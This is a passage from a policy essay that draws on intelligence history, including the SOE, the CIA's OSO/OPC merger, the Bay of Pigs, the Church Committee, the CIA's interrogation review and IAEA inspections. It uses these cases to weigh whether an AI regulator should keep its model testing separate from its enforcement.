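SOE and SIS did not keep to their division of labour, either. According to SOE and British Culture's *Amateur dangerous and bogus* (2025), SOE's intelligence work had outpaced that of SIS by late in the war, particularly in the Far East. This is unsurprising, since officers who live among resistance fighters learn a lot about the enemy even when collecting intelligence is not their job. An AI regulator with no testers would probably start collecting its own evidence in much the same way.

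By 1945 SIS and the Foreign Office both wanted to be rid of SOE, and the government closed it in January 1946. About 280 of its agents moved to SIS. Riffice gives three official reasons for returning special operations to SIS: to put them under the same authority as intelligence, to stop the two from duplicating and endangering each other's work, and to shrink the staff for peacetime. He adds that wartime saboteurs did not need to hide that Britain had sent them, but a peacetime government cannot admit to such operations and needs experienced officers to conceal them.

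The decision is weaker evidence than Riffice suggests. SIS had an interest in absorbing its rival, and most of SOE's work had ended with the war. Britain might have closed a separate sabotage service in 1946 even if it had worked perfectly.

### Two offices inside the CIA

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime American intelligence service, put spies, saboteurs, propagandists and analysts in different branches of one organisation. President Truman disbanded it in October 1945, sending the analysts to the State Department and the spies to the War Department.

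Congress created the CIA in 1947 for a different purpose. The State Department and the armed forces already had analysts, but their departments' policies often skewed their judgement, according to a history of the CIA in the Senate's Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976). Officials who remembered Pearl Harbor wanted analysis from people with no policy to defend.

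Within months the CIA had operations of its own to defend. In late 1947 Truman's advisers agreed that the United States needed secret propaganda against the Soviet Union, and Truman at first put the State Department in charge. The Secretary of State, George Marshall, refused, because exposure would discredit American diplomacy. The job went to the CIA largely because nobody else would take it, but the agency was also a convenient choice. A third of its staff had served in the OSS, and it could spend money without explaining to Congress what the money was for. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, gave it the task in December, in a directive called NSC 4/A.

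In June 1948 the directive NSC 10/2 extended covert action to political, economic and paramilitary operations and assigned it to a new Office of Policy Coordination (OPC). The CIA already had an Office of Special Operations (OSO), which ran spies. According to an internal history in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1973), covert action was kept separate so that it would not interfere with the collection of intelligence. OPC drew its staff and money from the CIA, but the Secretary of State chose its head, Frank Wisner, and it took its instructions from the State and Defense Departments. The CIA's director had little say in what OPC did.

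George Kennan, the State Department planner who had proposed the office, expected a small staff that might go years without an operation. He later told the Church Committee that it "did not work out at all the way I had conceived it". The committee's staff history gives these figures for OPC's growth:

| | 1949 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 302 | 2,812, plus 3,142 overseas contract personnel |
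| Budget | $4.7 million | $82 million |
| Overseas stations with OPC personnel | 7 | 47 |

The Korean War, which began in 1950, caused much of this growth, and the NSC kept asking for more operations without saying how it would approve them. OPC also drove its own growth, because it budgeted by project and judged its officers by the number and importance of their projects, which gave officers who wanted promotion a reason to start more. An AI regulator that promoted its enforcement staff for the number of orders they issued could give them a similar reason to issue more.

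OPC and OSO had separate staff at the same overseas stations and competed for agents. In Bangkok in 1952, OSO was trying to lure away an important official who worked with OPC, and the dispute became so serious that OSO's head had to intervene. The two offices also duplicated each other's communications, purchasing and dealings with other agencies. OSO's officers considered themselves the professionals, but OPC's newer recruits held better-paid posts and were promoted faster.

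OSO had a reason beyond jealousy to keep its distance from OPC. A good spy may go unnoticed for years, but even a successful covert operation has visible effects that can set off an investigation. OPC relied partly on OSO's secret contacts, so OPC's failures could expose people OSO had spent years recruiting.

These quarrels are weaker evidence against separating AI monitoring from intervention than they seem. An agent who meets two handlers runs twice the risk of being caught, and two offices can't both control him. An AI company can send the same test results to an institute and a regulator with little extra work and no danger to anyone. The American experiment was also a poor example of separation, because the offices shared a parent agency but took orders from different superiors, and for two years nobody below the NSC could settle their disputes.

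### The merger of 1952

Two reports in January 1949 recommended a single office. One came from Ferdinand Eberstadt's task force for a commission on government organisation, and the other from Allen Dulles, William Jackson and Matthias Correa, whom the NSC had asked to study the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* records that the Dulles group made 56 recommendations, including that OSO and OPC become one division. The NSC adopted a modified version in July. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, drew up a plan to carry it out that would have taken control of OPC from the State Department, but the NSC did not adopt his plan.

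General Walter Bedell Smith, who replaced Hillenkoetter in October 1950, had been Eisenhower's wartime chief of staff and was much harder to refuse. Within a week he announced that State and Defense would send OPC's instructions through him. But he told the NSC that he would not merge the offices. According to Ludwell Lee Montague's account of the merger, published with the OPC history, no record of Smith's reasons survives. The OPC history says he feared that covert action would interfere with long-range espionage.

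Smith instead tried to coordinate the two offices. He put Dulles over both and sent senior representatives abroad to watch their stations. A representative could advise a station chief but not command him. If the chief ignored the advice, the representative could appeal to Smith, who would issue the order himself. Montague judged this a poor system of command, though perhaps the best available while the offices remained separate.

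Dulles had wanted a merger since 1948 and worked towards it quietly. In 1951 OSO and OPC redrew their regional divisions to cover the same territories, then moved matching divisions into neighbouring rooms. By June a single chief ran both Latin American divisions. OSO's leaders responded by proposing a different kind of merger. Lyman Kirkpatrick, who became OSO's head that December, proposed that OSO control every contact with secret agents and underground groups, even for covert action, and leave OPC only work that needed no such contacts. OSO's intelligence collectors would then have decided what risks OPC's operators could take with OSO's sources.

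Smith changed his mind in October 1951, when the NSC ordered a further expansion of covert action, including guerrilla warfare in China. He saw that he could not pass this work to the military, and if the CIA had to do it, he preferred one chain of command. His order of 15 July 1952, which took effect on 1 August, put OSO and OPC under Wisner, by then a deputy director of the CIA. (The Congressional Research Service dates the merger to 1953.) Smith promised to protect long-range espionage from "short term variations in the prosecution of the Cold War".

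The Church Committee's staff concluded that the promise did not hold and that the merger favoured covert action over collection as much as possible. Wisner's experience and interests were in operations. Officers in the field also won recognition faster for visible results than for the slow recruitment of spies. A former senior official told the staff that collection was the hardest work of all and that planting an article in a local newspaper was much easier.

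In 1955 a task force under General Mark Clark reached a similar view. It found that the CIA's secret collection on the Soviet Union had suffered because Dulles, by then the director, and others spent too much time on Cold War operations. It recommended returning to something close to the old division between OSO and OPC, but this did not happen.

The merger was probably not the only cause. OPC already had more staff and money than OSO by June 1952, so covert action was ahead of collection before the two combined. Presidents also wanted covert action, especially after the CIA helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Recruiting spies in the Soviet Union would have been difficult under any arrangement, and in western Europe the CIA got much of its intelligence from friendly services because that was easier than recruiting agents. The available budget figures can't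 settle the matter because they don't separate collection from covert action. Together the two took 74 per cent of the CIA's budget in 1952 and an average of 54 per cent from 1953 to 1961.

Still, the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on secrecy. When one manager runs both kinds of work, the kind that produces quick, visible results tends to attract the money and the ambitious staff. In an AI regulator, enforcement might crowd out patient testing. Testing could also crowd out enforcement, since it seldom brings the lawsuits and political trouble that follow an order to a powerful company. The EU AI Office's early record of many questions and no orders fits that second pattern better.

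### Analysts behind a wall

The merger did not include the CIA's analysts, who worked in a separate directorate under the same director. The Church Committee's staff found that in the 1950s spies and analysts practically never talked to each other, although they worked in the same agency. The merged offices, known as the clandestine service, summarised reports from the field before analysts saw them, and described their sources so vaguely that the analysts could not judge how reliable the sources were. The analysts came to rely mainly on public material and intercepted communications.

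The clandestine service also decided which requests for information to accept. It had good reasons to guard its sources, since a careless word could get an agent killed. But this secrecy kept analysts from questioning the operators' information, without stopping the operators from acting on their own reading of it.

The CIA's internal separation protected the staff who ran covert operations from scrutiny by those whose job was to judge the evidence. Proposals for separation inside an AI regulator usually have a different aim, which is to protect the testers from pressure by enforcement staff.

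### Planning the Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to replace Castro's government. It included an exile opposition, radio propaganda, a network of agents in Cuba and a small force that would train guerrillas. Richard Bissell, who had managed the CIA's U-2 spy plane with great success, now headed the clandestine service and so was responsible for both espionage and covert action. A task force in his directorate ran the project and had its own intelligence unit.

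The attempt to build up a guerrilla force went badly. Airdrops missed their targets and Castro's security forces caught many of the agents. By November 1960 these failures had led the same managers to switch to a larger plan, which was to land a brigade of exiles on the coast with aircraft and tanks.

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and had the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, assess a landing near the town of Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast. Their report in early February gave it a "fair chance" of ultimate success. The general who led the assessment later said he had meant odds of about three in ten. But the report did not give that number, so people who wanted to go ahead could read the phrase as encouragement. It is much harder to misread the tester in the earlier example, who reports success in nine runs out of twenty.

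Kennedy thought the Trinidad plan looked too much like an American invasion. Within days, Bissell's staff produced a new plan that moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, a more isolated stretch of coast with an airstrip. The Joint Chiefs said they still preferred Trinidad but considered this the best of the alternatives. The new site was surrounded by swamp and far from the mountains where the exiles could have escaped to fight as guerrillas, although Kennedy seems to have still believed they could escape there.

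The CIA's analysts did not help judge the plan. No one officially told Robert Amory, who headed their directorate, or the Board of National Estimates, which wrote the government's most authoritative assessments. Amory's staff knew a good deal about Cuba. The board had concluded in a December 1960 estimate that Castro was firmly in control, and in March 1961 its chairman, Sherman Kent, told Dulles that Castro's position was likely to grow stronger. Someone planning an invasion could take Kent's memo as a reason to hurry, but the same evidence would have been a reason to doubt that Cubans would rise up to support a landing, had Dulles asked Kent about that.

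Moving the analysts to another department would not have been enough to get them consulted. Roger Hilsman ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had no connection to Bissell. When he heard rumours of the landing and asked if his experts could study it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because the plan was too secret.

### The landing and the inquiries

On 15 April 1961 eight bombers flown by exiles attacked Castro's airfields and destroyed part of his small air force. The cover story, that the pilots were defectors from Castro's forces, began to collapse almost at once and embarrassed the United States at the United Nations. On the evening of 16 April, with the exiles already at sea, Kennedy cancelled a second strike planned for dawn. Rusk offered to let Bissell and General Charles Cabell, Dulles's deputy, argue the point with the president by telephone, but they declined.

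The brigade landed on 17 April. Castro's remaining planes put two supply ships out of action and drove the others away, and the exiles ran short of ammunition. Kennedy had ruled out using American forces and largely kept to that. By the end of 19 April the fighting was over, with more than a hundred of the exiles dead and nearly 1,200 captured.

After the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, President Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to find out what had gone wrong. Taylor's group included the president's brother Robert, Admiral Arleigh Burke and CIA director Allen Dulles. Two of its four members, Burke and Dulles, came from organisations that had reviewed or prepared the plan. In June the group reported that the immediate cause of defeat was a shortage of ammunition, which resulted from the loss of ships and the failure to destroy Castro's planes. It blamed these partly on limits on air attacks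 that were meant to hide the American role. The group concluded that an operation of this size could not be kept deniable, and that officials should have recognised by about November 1960 that it was no longer suitable for the CIA to run covertly.

Taylor's group also found that the planners had not always put their case to senior officials forcefully enough, and that the government had no proper system for managing such an operation. According to the Church Committee, Taylor's group recommended a permanent body of senior officials to review covert operations. It did not recommend separating intelligence from covert action, a question that later inquiries took up again.

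The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, was harsher. In 1952 he had fought to keep espionage independent of covert action. In his report of October 1961, he blamed the CIA more than the president. He wrote that the agency had let the project outgrow what it could do or conceal, had misjudged the strength of Castro's government and had relied on the people running the operation to evaluate the intelligence. He also found that it had not asked capable officers outside the project for a detached appraisal, or told Kennedy that success had become doubtful. With better planning, he argued, the president might never have faced a last-minute decision about air strikes.

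This most closely matches the fear that people who act on evidence will misjudge it. But Kirkpatrick was not a neutral witness. He contracted polio within days of the 1952 merger and lost the second-ranking post in the new service as a result, and some colleagues thought he was using the report to settle scores. Montague, writing long afterwards, called him highly ambitious and said his constant aim in the early 1950s had been to outflank Wisner. Kirkpatrick may still have been right, and some of his points are easy to check, such as the exclusion of Amory's analysts.

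In a long reply in January 1962, which Bissell endorsed, his deputy Tracy Barnes argued that the operation failed because the exiles lost control of the air after officials outside the CIA restricted the bombing for political reasons. The planners rejected the charge that the project had received no independent appraisal, since the Joint Chiefs had studied it more than once. They also denied having counted on an immediate uprising. They said the exiles were supposed to hold a beachhead first, and that support was expected to grow once Cubans saw that the landing had succeeded.

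The argument about the Joint Chiefs is fair, but their review had weaknesses. They had studied the Trinidad plan at some length but its replacement only briefly. They also treated the project as the CIA's responsibility and did not press their doubts, and a second opinion is worth less when the people giving it will not have to answer for the result.

### Did the president cause the failure?

Defenders of the CIA went further and held Kennedy responsible for the defeat. He moved the landing away from Trinidad, reduced the first air strike and cancelled the second. Any organisation might have failed after such changes, and dividing the CIA in two would not have stopped a president from making them. On this view, the case is about political leadership and offers little guidance on how to organise an intelligence service.

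Kennedy's decisions clearly hurt the brigade's chances on the beach, and the course of the fighting supports the planners on that point. It is much less clear that more bombing would have brought down Castro. Some 1,400 men would still have faced an army and militia many times larger, and nobody had good evidence that enough Cubans would join them. The Joint Chiefs had said that even their preferred plan ultimately depended on support inside Cuba.

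Kennedy's choices depended partly on what the planners told him. He approved a quiet landing because they led him to believe one could work. Notes Dulles left in his papers suggest that the planners expected Kennedy to relax his limits once the operation was in trouble, because he would not want it to fail. If so, they had a reason not to press him about the plan's weaknesses beforehand. Bissell conceded in his memoirs that he had been so involved in the project that his desire to go ahead may have overridden his judgement.

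That admission supports the belief that the power to act can bias people who assess evidence, but it doesn't show that merging OSO and OPC caused the bias. A separate covert action service would also have had someone like Bissell in charge, and probably its own intelligence unit, just as SOE and OPC did their own planning. But the merger also gave Bissell control of the spies, so no independent espionage chief could tell the president that the reports from Cuba did not support the plan.

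However, a separate espionage chief would have needed to know about the plan. Secrecy kept it from both Amory, who worked in the same agency as the planners, and Hilsman, who worked in another department. For an AI regulator, a reviewer's legal right to see the evidence before a decision is therefore at least as important as where the reviewer works.

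## Intelligence inquiries and reforms after 1961

Officials proposed splitting the CIA soon after the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, wanted to put its covert functions in a new agency under the State Department, and studies for Secretary of State Dean Rusk reached a similar conclusion. Jonathan Gross recounted this in an Amherst College student thesis, which survives with the CIA's reply in Turner's *Correspondence with (Sanitized)* (1977). Kennedy instead told his new CIA director, John McCone, to leave the agency's daily work to a deputy and concentrate on coordinating all the intelligence agencies. Roger Hilsman, then at the State Department, recalled that "nothing really came of it".

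Members of Congress, commissions and former officials later suggested other ways to divide the agency, many of which the Congressional Research Service has catalogued.

| Year | Who proposed it | What would have moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Arthur Schlesinger Jr. | Covert functions, to a new agency under the State Department |
| 1976 | Representatives Les Aspin and Ron Dellums; Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director | Analysis, to an agency separate from spying and covert action |
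| 1992 | Senator David Boren and Representative Dave McCurdy | Analysis, to an office under a new Director of National Intelligence |
| 1996 | Staff of the House Intelligence Committee | The clandestine service, out of the CIA |
| 2004 | The 9/11 Commission | Paramilitary operations, to the Defense Department |

Most of these plans would have kept spies and covert operators together and separated the analysts from them. Only the 9/11 Commission clearly wanted to separate covert operators from spies, and it wanted to move only the armed ones. Congress never came close to undoing the 1952 merger, partly because hardly anyone asked it to. An AI regulator that followed most of these plans would keep testers with enforcement staff and have someone else judge what all the evidence shows.

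### What the Church Committee left undecided

The Senate set up the Church Committee in 1975, after press reports of assassination plots and spying on Americans. It counted some 900 major or sensitive covert projects since 1961 and several thousand smaller ones. According to the committee's staff, covert operations had dominated the CIA in the 1960s, while senior officials used its analysis inconsistently. One observer called analysis "the stepchild of the intelligence community". The committee also found evidence that analysts working on Cambodia and Chile had not learned in time what their own government was doing there, even though they worked in the same agency as the operators.

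The committee's final report, in April 1976, included a page on whether to separate analysis from spying and covert action, and whether someone other than the CIA's director should lead the intelligence agencies as a whole. Gross quoted much of it. The committee thought separation could give analysts more money and attention and make them less partial to the CIA's own sources. It would also free the nation's chief intelligence officer from managing every agency while running one of them. But he might lose the influence he had from commanding the clandestine service, and that service might lose support and would need a new chain of command to the president. Separation might also discourage analysts and spies from talking to each other, which they had only recently begun to do.

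The committee did not choose between these arguments. It asked the permanent intelligence committees, which Congress was about to create, to consider the question. But it also recommended a legal charter that would make the CIA responsible for secret collection, counterintelligence, covert action and finished analysis, so in practice it endorsed the existing arrangement until someone made a better case for changing it.

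The committee's firmer recommendations dealt with what the CIA could do and who had to approve it. It wanted to ban assassinations and attempts to subvert democratic governments, and to require the president to authorise covert action and tell Congress about it. The CIA's own history, *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*, emphasises that the senators still thought the country needed to be able to take covert action, with safeguards. The scandals that led to the committee were mostly about illegal or immoral conduct, which clearer rules addressed more directly than reorganisation would have.

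### Why Congress left the agency whole

The new intelligence committees spent their first years trying to write legal charters for all the agencies. Their 1978 bill ran to more than 170 pages, and few people liked it. Some critics thought it would legitimise covert action, while others thought its restrictions would endanger the country. The bill never left committee, and a second attempt met even heavier criticism. Meanwhile, Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan issued their own orders on how the agencies should work, partly to forestall Congress. Since the mid-1970s, however, the executive has had to tell the intelligence committees more and more about covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*.

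Boren and McCurdy's 1992 plan failed for a different reason. It would have given a new director power over intelligence money and staff throughout the government, including the Defense Department. The department strongly opposed the plan, and the armed services committees had concerns too. Their opposition is weak evidence about whether analysts should work alongside spies, because the main fight was over who would control the Pentagon's intelligence budget.

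The Aspin-Brown Commission did consider the merits of splitting the CIA's analysis and operations into separate agencies. Its first chairman, Les Aspin, had proposed splitting the CIA in 1976, but he died before the commission finished. In *The Central Intelligence Agency*, a chapter of its 1996 report, the commission considered witnesses' arguments that separate agencies would manage operations better, make analysts less reliant on the CIA's spies and bring in more outside experts. It saw "some merit" in these arguments but concluded that the costs and uncertain results outweighed any benefits. It added that recent efforts to bring analysts and spies closer together seemed to be helping both. It wanted covert action to stay with people "intimately familiar with clandestine intelligence activities".

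The chapter contains no measurements to support these judgements. The commission may well have been right about how disruptive reorganising would be, and that is a good reason not to break up an established agency. It is a much weaker reason to design a new agency the same way, because a government setting up its first AI regulator would have no thirty-year careers or shared files to disrupt.

In December 2004, Congress made one of the separations that the Church Committee had discussed. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies, a role previously held by the head of the CIA. Analysts, spies and covert operators stayed together in the CIA.

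### The 9/11 Commission and the CIA's soldiers

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended in July 2004 that the Defense Department take the lead in paramilitary operations. Before the attacks, the CIA had relied on foreign fighters organised by officers without the necessary military training, and the commission found the results unsatisfactory. It also thought the United States could not afford to build two forces for secret military operations. Under the proposal, the CIA would have kept its spies and its non-paramilitary covert action.

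The commission was therefore concerned about skill and duplication. It did not argue that officers who ran paramilitary operations would distort intelligence, so its proposal offers little support for separating AI testing from enforcement to prevent bias. The proposal is more relevant to an AI regulator that tries to build an expensive testing laboratory when a capable one already exists elsewhere.

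President Bush asked the Defense Department and the CIA to study the transfer. In 2005 their heads, Donald Rumsfeld and Porter Goss, advised against it, and the CIA kept its paramilitary officers. Supporters of that decision argued that small CIA teams could move quickly and use contacts the agency's spies had already made. A CIA team had reached northern Afghanistan about two weeks after the attacks, ahead of American special forces. Some people also worried that soldiers on deniable missions might lose the protection the laws of war give uniformed troops.

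Rumsfeld's advice deserves more weight than Goss's because Rumsfeld was turning down new work for his department, while Goss was defending work his agency already did. The CQC's warnings about absorbing England's healthcare investigators deserve more weight for the same reason, although a department can have many reasons to avoid a difficult job.

Taking covert action away from the CIA might not have reduced it, either. In the 1980s Congress sharply limited what intelligence agencies could do in Central America. Largely because of those limits, according to the Congressional Research Service, staff of the National Security Council (NSC) became involved in secretly supporting Nicaraguan rebels. This moved the activity to a White House office with even less outside supervision. Similarly, a law that denied an AI body the power to delay releases would not stop a president's staff from phoning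 a company to ask for a delay.

### The case for separation, and the CIA's reply

Gross argued in his thesis that having covert operators so readily available tempted presidents to use them. The CIA's director took part in the NSC and its seven committees, so he could offer a covert operation whenever they discussed a foreign problem. Gross thought that politicians would think of covert action more often if the person briefing them also ran it, though he did not accuse directors of plotting this. Two of President Eisenhower's advisers had reportedly raised a related concern in 1956, complaining of "bright, highly graded young men who must be doing something all the time".

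Under Gross's plan, the nation's chief intelligence officer would keep the analysts but lose control of operations. A small separate agency under the Secretary of State would spy and carry out some covert action, but would not run paramilitary campaigns. William Colby, a former CIA director, had objected that analysts would make more artificial judgements if they were further from "the smell of a problem". Gross replied that analysts had never been that close. He cited Donald Morris, a CIA officer for 16 years, who said he did not know the person in analysis he reported to. When headquarters wanted to know about Soviet steel, Morris received a written notice rather than a call from an analyst.

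One officer's memories cannot establish how the whole agency worked, though they fit the Church Committee's account of the 1950s. They suggest that separating analysts from spies would have lost the CIA little, but only because it had gained so little from keeping them together. Colby could instead have concluded from the same evidence that the two groups should work more closely.

In unsigned comments on the thesis, the CIA mostly avoided the question of structure. It complained that Gross relied on incomplete and biased public sources, and said that any institutional leaning towards covert action was "diminished, if not absent today". Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, praised the paper in a letter of June 1977 but thought much of its material concerned "the CIA of the past". He wrote that covert action now took a very small and shrinking share of the budget. Each operation also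 needed approval from a cabinet-level committee and the president, and seven congressional committees received reports.

These were real changes, but a later president could reverse some of them without altering the CIA's structure. Turner seems to have become less confident. In 1985 he called for less covert action than the Reagan administration was using. He also called for different people to lead the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a whole, saying that one person could not do both jobs well.

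The main practical argument for keeping spies and covert operators together is that both need the same contacts, false identities and skills, so separate services compete for them, as the CIA's two rival offices did before 1952. Neither Turner nor the agency, in its comments, made this argument. Gross had largely conceded it, since his new agency would still have done both kinds of work and used its spies' existing contacts for covert action.

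Haviland Smith, a retired CIA station chief, wanted the separation of intelligence collection from covert action that Gross had avoided. In *Intelligence collection and covert action*, he argued that combining the two, a product of the early Cold War, had damaged the agency's ability to collect useful and timely intelligence. He would have preferred to abolish covert action, but if that was impossible, he wanted it moved out of the spies' organisation. He was concerned about information that only people can supply, such as a well-placed source's report of an enemy missile project years before a satellite could see the first test.

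AI testers also depend on insiders for some of the information they need, but intervening puts those insiders at less risk than it puts spies' sources. A source may be executed if a covert operation draws attention to him, whereas an engineer is more likely to lose her job.

### The CIA judges its own interrogations

After the 2001 attacks the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some to waterboarding, prolonged sleep deprivation and other brutal treatment, which it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". The same agency questioned the prisoners, analysed their answers and told the president and Congress how well the techniques worked. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009.

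In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of about 500 pages from its much longer study of the programme. Its staff had examined more than six million pages of CIA records and identified 119 prisoners, at least 39 of whom had undergone the techniques. The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had justified them with inaccurate claims.

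The staff had checked 20 of the successes the CIA cited most often, and found its account of each wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the prisoner's information had nothing to do with the success. In others the CIA already had the information or could have got it elsewhere. For example, the agency said the techniques had helped it find the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden. The staff found that the most accurate information about the courier from any CIA prisoner came from Hassan Ghul, who gave it before the agency used the techniques on him. The CIA replied that other prisoners who had undergone the techniques also gave useful information, and that two senior prisoners' obvious lies about the courier had convinced analysts that he was important.

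The committee also found that the CIA had never carried out a credible, comprehensive review of whether the techniques worked. Informal assessments came from people who had helped develop or manage the programme and from contractors who profited from it. The agency asked two outsiders for a review, but one said he lacked the expertise and the other said he lacked the information. Two contract psychologists helped devise the techniques, used them on prisoners and then assessed the results.

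The CIA rejected the charge that it had systematically misled people. It maintained that interrogations of prisoners who had undergone the techniques produced valuable intelligence, but said nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it too. It accepted, however, that it had failed to analyse the techniques' effectiveness comprehensively and independently. It also admitted that letting contractors assess the techniques they had designed and used was a conflict of interest. This admission is stronger evidence about organisation than either side's claims about what the interrogations achieved, because it holds whichever side is right.

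Six Republican members of the committee wrote a long dissent. They objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The majority blamed a Justice Department criminal investigation for this and said the staff had used records of earlier interviews. The Republicans also argued that the study credited ordinary questioning with information that had followed harsh treatment. For instance, a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah helped identify an American recruit, José Padilla, months before the CIA formally began using harsh techniques on Abu Zubaydah, but after he had gone without sleep for most of several days.

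The Republicans had a point about interviews, which might have revealed what officers believed when they made their claims, but records are better evidence of whether the claims were true. The dispute over Abu Zubaydah also shows the importance of defining a technique, which an independent evaluator should ideally have done before the programme began. Without an agreed definition, two groups of senators could each find support for their own view in the same records.

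The Senate committee was a separate monitor, but it was slow and depended on the CIA for access. The agency did not brief the full committee until September 2006, about four years after the interrogation programme began. In 2005 the head of the clandestine service had ordered interrogation videotapes destroyed. Committee staff later had to read the CIA's records in a building the agency provided, and CIA employees improperly searched the computer files the staff were using there. The director, John Brennan, apologised in 2014. A separate AI monitor that had to examine evidence on a company's own computers could face similar problems.

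The study contributed to a law Congress passed in 2015 that generally restricted government interrogators to methods in a published army manual. The committee could not order the CIA to do anything, but its members could legislate, which AISI's staff cannot.

Splitting covert action from spying would probably not have prevented the false claims, because a separate interrogation agency would have had at least as much reason to report success. The CIA needed an evaluator outside the programme, with the expertise and access that its two outside reviewers lacked. When an AI regulator orders a company to add a safeguard, someone other than the official who ordered it should also check whether it worked.

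### Analysts and operators in the same room

Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, saw the 2014 study as a reason to replace the CIA with two smaller, strictly separate agencies, one for analysis and one for clandestine operations. He blamed centres that mixed analysts with operators for skewed intelligence before the Iraq war and for abuse in secret prisons. He thought analysts needed outside experts to challenge them, which was difficult in an organisation built around secrecy.

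Brennan instead brought analysts and operators together. In March 2015 he announced that the CIA would group its work into ten mission centres, each for a region or a problem such as terrorism. His model was the existing Counterterrorism Center, which had run the interrogation programme. Michael Morell, a former deputy director, called the centre the agency's most successful component of the previous decade.

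The argument for having analysts and operators work closely together is strongest in judging sources, where the old separation had failed. An analyst who can walk across the room and ask an operator how a source knows something is less likely to be fooled, and she can explain which missing fact would change her mind. An operator may also avoid a pointless risk if he knows the analysts already have the answer.

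In *Why Spies and Analysts Shouldn't Mingle*, published in The American Conservative, former CIA officer Philip Giraldi recalls breaking protocol in the 1970s to consult the agency's lead analyst on left-wing parties in Europe before he moved there. The meeting helped him greatly, but he later wondered if he had adopted the analyst's views and so misread what he saw. He feared that closer work between spies and analysts would encourage groupthink and remove the "second pair of eyes" that separation provided. He also worried that analysts who knew what politicians wanted to hear would pass those wishes on to the spies.

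A group of retired intelligence officers made a similar appeal to President Obama in Truthout's *US Intel Vets Oppose Brennan's CIA Plan*. They recalled that George Shultz, Secretary of State in the 1980s, had "grave doubts" about some of the intelligence he received and had said the CIA's involvement in operations "colored" its analysis. Shultz disagreed with the CIA's director on policy, so he was not a neutral judge of its work. But he was one of the people the intelligence was meant to inform, and a report loses much of its value when a decision-maker distrusts it, even if it is accurate.

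The retired officers' account of the Iraq war gives less support to separation. An American officer who had met an Iraqi source known as Curveball doubted his story about mobile weapons laboratories. A CIA supervisor replied by email that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The retired officers blamed the agency's leaders for giving the White House the evidence it wanted, and acknowledged that little can prevent distortion that comes from the top. A president could put the same pressure on a separate analysis agency.

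The retired officers had a better example in Thomas Fingar, who supervised a 2007 assessment that Iran had stopped working on a nuclear weapon four years earlier. The finding made it much harder for President Bush to justify an attack. Fingar worked for the new Director of National Intelligence and had no covert operations to defend. The officers gave most of the credit to his character, and one assessment is not enough to tell how much his position helped.

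Brennan's successors kept the mission centres but changed what they covered. In 2017 the CIA added centres for Iran and Korea. In 2021 the director, William Burns, folded those two back into regional centres and created one for China and another for technology and other global problems. The CIA has not published a comparison of its analysis before and after 2015, so outsiders cannot tell whether better information about sources helped analysts more than any loss of independence hurt them.

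### How similar is the CIA to an AI regulator?

Officials at an AI regulator could be as tempted to defend their own interventions as CIA officials were. They could feel this temptation even if the regulator worked openly, although secrecy makes it harder for others to notice.

Most regulators have no close equivalent to the CIA's relationship with the president. The CIA was the only intelligence agency that reported directly to him, Bruemmer wrote in *Intelligence Community Reorganization* (1992), and its director's influence depended heavily on that relationship. The president receives the agency's intelligence, orders its covert action and can dismiss its director. A director who reports that an operation is failing is therefore often criticising the president's own decision. A regulator with a fixed legal mandate, published decisions and a leader whom ministers cannot easily remove has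 less reason to please one person.

An AI company can also contest an intervention more easily than the target of a covert operation can. A foreign government may not know who is responsible for an operation, and usually can't challenge it in an American court. The company knows who ordered it to stop and can sue, lobby ministers or complain to the press. These options make unjustified interventions easier to correct, but they may also make a regulator reluctant to intervene at all. The CIA's history is therefore a better guide to how officials defend an intervention they have already made than to how often an AI regulator would intervene.

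AI oversight resembles the CIA more as it becomes more secret and moves closer to a head of government. The EU AI Office answers to courts and a parliament as well as to the Commission. The American testing centre already works in more secrecy and, reportedly, closer to the president. If it also gained a say over when companies may release AI systems, it could share the CIA's difficulty in telling a president that his own decision was wrong.

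## Weapons inspectors and the bodies that act on their findings

Weapons inspectors gather some of the same information as spies, but openly and with at least the reluctant consent of the government they inspect. They have little power to punish that government. The countries that set up inspectorates have mostly left punishment to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Arms control therefore has decades of experience with assigning monitoring and enforcement to separate bodies.

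A monitor that is formally separate from the body that intervenes may not be separate in practice. Formal separation exists when a treaty or statute gives monitoring to one body and intervention to another. Actual separation depends on what people do, such as whether an inspector also reports to a government that is planning an attack. Perceived separation is whether the inspected state and onlookers believe the two jobs are separate. The inspected state cares most about actual separation, but it can usually see only formal separation and has to guess whether the jobs are separate in practice.

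### From the inspector to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Its inspectors visit sites, take samples and compare the results with the country's own accounts. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974) obliges Iran to accept these inspections. Iran can object to particular inspectors, and the agency must then propose others.

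Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors who find that a country has broken its obligations report this to the Director General, who must pass it to the Board of Governors. The Board consists of 35 governments, including those most advanced in nuclear technology, and decides most questions by simple majority. If it agrees with the inspectors, it must tell the country to fix the violation and must report it to the Security Council, among others. The Board can also cut off nuclear assistance, but this has little effect on a country that receives none. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council, whose binding decisions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* explains.

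The inspectors therefore supply the evidence, one group of governments judges it, and a partly different group decides how to respond. AISI's testers have more freedom, because they can give their own judgment of how dangerous a model is.

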